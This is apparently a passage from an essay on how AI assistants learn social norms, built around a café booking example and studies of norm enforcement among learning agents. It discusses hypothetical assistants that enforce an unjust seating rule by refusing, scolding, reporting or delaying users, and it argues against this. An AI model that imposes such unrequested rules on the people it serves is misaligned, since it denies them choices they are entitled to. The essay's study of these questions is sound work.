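These agents complied only because breaking a norm carried an internal penalty, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that such penalties can help stabilise inefficient or harmful norms. They expect agents to reach better norms if they choose more strategically which ones to follow. The penalty is not inherently bad, since in their other experiments it sustained norms that kept the apple fields alive and raised everyone's total reward.

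Even a pointless norm may benefit a group. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, trained groups of artificial agents to forage for berries of 24 colours. Each berry earns 4 points, but one colour is poisonous, and an agent that eats it earns only 1 point per berry starting 100 steps later. The delay makes the cause very hard to find. Agents can also fire a beam at one another, which takes 20 points from the user and 35 from the target.

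In some groups, eating the poisonous berry puts a mark on the agent that the others can see. Whoever hits a marked agent collects 35 points, a net gain of 15. In other groups, eating a harmless berry of a second colour also triggers the mark. The researchers call this second taboo a silly rule.

Without any taboo, the groups never learned to avoid the poison. They did better with one taboo and better still with two. Some groups with only the useful taboo relapsed into punishing innocent agents, but groups that also had the silly rule did not. Köster and colleagues think the extra taboo gives agents more practice at punishing the right targets, which they must learn before anyone has a reason to avoid what the group punishes.

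The gain in total reward did not last as long. When the researchers divided training into ten stages, the groups with the silly rule earned clearly more in the third and fourth, with weaker evidence of an advantage for a little longer. The advantage then disappeared, perhaps because punishing agents for eating a harmless berry wastes reward. Each successful punishment lowers the group's total by 20 points, and the silly rule leads to more punishments. The advantage tended to be larger when the poison was harder to identify.

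Köster and colleagues build on an earlier simulation by Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, which found a different benefit of silly rules. Members of a group need to know whether it still enforces its important rules, but people may rarely break those. Silly rules give members more chances to see enforcement. When members' confidence in enforcement dropped, groups with silly rules maintained their size better, provided the rules imposed a small enough burden.

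A defender of the terrace rule could use this argument to say that the rule, however pointless, gives the town practice in upholding its standards. But the berry taboo bound everybody equally and left 22 other safe colours worth just as much, while the terrace rule binds only women, and Berta loses 3.00 on an average visit because of it. A town that wanted practice could use a rule that binds everyone, such as requiring every customer to greet the waiter.

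A learner watching the trained agents could correctly infer two rules from the two colours they avoid, but it could not tell from their avoidance which rule keeps them healthy.

### Should the assistant follow the town's norms?

An assistant that ignores norms and tries to give people what they want can still adopt an unjust norm, just as a system that follows norms can. The assistant with one number per woman kept women indoors in this way, without ever representing a rule. The norm is harder to notice in such a system because it is recorded as a preference.

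Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that designers should align a system with standards suited to its social role, such as the role of an assistant, instead of with anyone's preferences. The people whom the system affects should negotiate those standards. In the café example, the assistant has to meet standards that people could agree on for a booking assistant, and the women must be among those who agree. It doesn't have to adopt whatever custom it finds in the square. A good model might be a head waiter who tells a guest that a table is draughty and seats her there if she still wants it.

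The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay on AI agents and democracy, which builds on Hadfield's work with Weingast, goes further. It argues that no list of values or rules, however democratically collected, can keep up with a society whose norms depend on what millions of people do and expect each day. It concludes that AI agents need "normative competence", the ability to detect sanctions, work out which behaviour drew them, and adjust. It also argues that agents should have incentives to comply with norms and help enforce them.

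Hadfield and Weingast's example of a dishonest seller shows the reason for demanding enforcement, though the demand sounds alarming in the terrace example. The seller deals honestly with two buyers because he would lose both if he cheated either one. If an assistant that never joins a boycott takes over one buyer's purchases, he can cheat the other buyer and keep the assistant's business. As software takes over more buying and hiring, the threat of a boycott could stop keeping many sellers and employers honest.

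Coggins and Steinert object that norms reflect what people expect, and those expectations may be unjust. White Americans widely supported racial segregation, and majorities once thought women unfit to vote. A system that learned only to follow the norms of a segregated town would learn to help segregate it. Negotiating the norms doesn't remove the problem. If a few experts choose a robot's norms, they impose their own idea of what is good on its users. If the users vote, 51% can overrule 49%. And if people believe they are alone in disliking a norm, they may speak up for it in a meeting where the group could have dropped it.

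The essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute partly answers this question by noting that a stable order can change its norms. Legislatures and courts, for example, came to require businesses to serve customers of all races. The essay also notes that a wider group sets limits on the norms of smaller groups within it. A religious community in the United States may shun members for immodest dress but may not physically abuse children. If the café is in a country whose law forbids businesses to seat customers by sex, a competent assistant could cite that law against the terrace rule. Without such a law, the essay's answer is weaker, because nobody enacted the terrace rule and so no council or court can amend it.

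A better argument for paying attention to bad norms is that somebody else bears the consequences when the assistant ignores them. If it books Berta onto the terrace in the name of equality, the neighbours stare at her. People also rely on norms whose purpose they couldn't explain. Köster and colleagues mention Latin American cooks who add a handful of ash to the pot when they prepare maize, and who generally cite tradition as the reason. An assistant that discarded every rule it saw no point in would have advised them to leave out the ash, which helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, a disease that can kill.

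Both points are good reasons to know the norm and warn people about it, but not good reasons to enforce it. Berta is the one who gets stared at, so she should decide whether the sun is worth the stares. The ash example is a reason not to abolish a practice just because nobody can explain it, but the women subject to the terrace rule can explain quite well what they lose by it if someone asks in a way that lets them answer.

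### What designers can do

The first thing to get right is the record. Four designs would give Berta the following value on each visit, if she accepts whatever table the assistant books:

| What the assistant does | Home, others watching | Home, alone | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records the rule as her dislike | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Enforces the rule wherever it applies | 0 | 0 | +3 |
| Ignores the rule and books the terrace | −3 | +3 | +3 |
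| Records her taste and her norm cost separately | 0 | +3 | +3 |

Separate records do at least as well as any other design in every column. They need a third entry for endorsement, because Dora gives up the sun on principle and would not want a sunny table in the city. Her approval of the rule is a reason to book her indoors, but not to book Berta there. An assistant that averaged the two women's views into one local value would lose that difference.

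Separate records also create a privacy risk that the single number did not. A file recording that Berta would love the terrace but fears her mother-in-law contains what she has been hiding. In the Riyadh experiment, Bursztyn and colleagues protected the men by splitting the information. The local surveyors had names and telephone numbers but never the answers, while the researchers had the answers and only the last three digits of each number. The researchers also turned every other chair to face the back of the room, and mixed in questions about the minimum wage to make the survey look like a general one about work.

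An assistant that books for Berta by name can't divide what it knows about her in that way. It can instead use anonymous surveys to estimate how tastes vary across the town, and ask Berta only when her answer matters, such as when she books in another city. It then doesn't store the answer. She may have to answer the same question twice, but that seems a minor inconvenience in a town where the answer could get her into trouble.

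Whether the assistant asks her depends on how uncertain it still is about her preference. If it would otherwise book her indoors, asking is worth 3 times the probability that she likes terraces. An assistant that has never considered that a rule might explain her choice puts that probability at 4.7% after one indoor visit, so asking is worth 0.14, and after a second visit less than 0.01. Even a small nuisance outweighs that, so it never asks. An assistant that allows for a rule, and has seen ten women each stay indoors once, puts the probability at 48% and the value of asking at 1.4. An overconfident assistant therefore gives up its easiest way of finding out that it is wrong.

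A workable limit on enforcement in the café is that the assistant may tell Berta what is likely to happen on the terrace, but may not refuse her, scold her, report her or make her wait. According to *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, people adjust how they punish after watching others do it, so an assistant that scolds could also teach the customers to scold.

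The dishonest seller shows that it would be wrong to take the same line everywhere. An assistant should probably stop buying from him, because he took something from someone. The neighbours may reply that a woman on the terrace takes something from them too, since the sight upsets them. Designers have to decide whether being upset counts as a harm. If an assistant treats displeasure alone as a harm, it will end up enforcing every norm whose violation upsets anyone.

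The assistant still supports the rule when it seats women indoors. In the table, the design with separate records books Berta inside while others are watching, because that suits her, and passers-by see one more woman who appears to agree with the rule. The Saudi results suggest a remedy: ask people privately what they think, then tell them the total. This addresses their beliefs about what others think and leaves everyone free to act as they like. It could also backfire, since the answers might show that most of the town does want women indoors. Berta's fears would then be justified, and publishing the answers would have strengthened the rule.

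A more modest step is to exclude the assistant's own bookings from its evidence and from any statement about what people in the town prefer. If the assistant makes nine bookings in ten, this discards most of its data. But the remaining tenth are tables that women chose themselves, and those visits would change first if the neighbours stopped staring.
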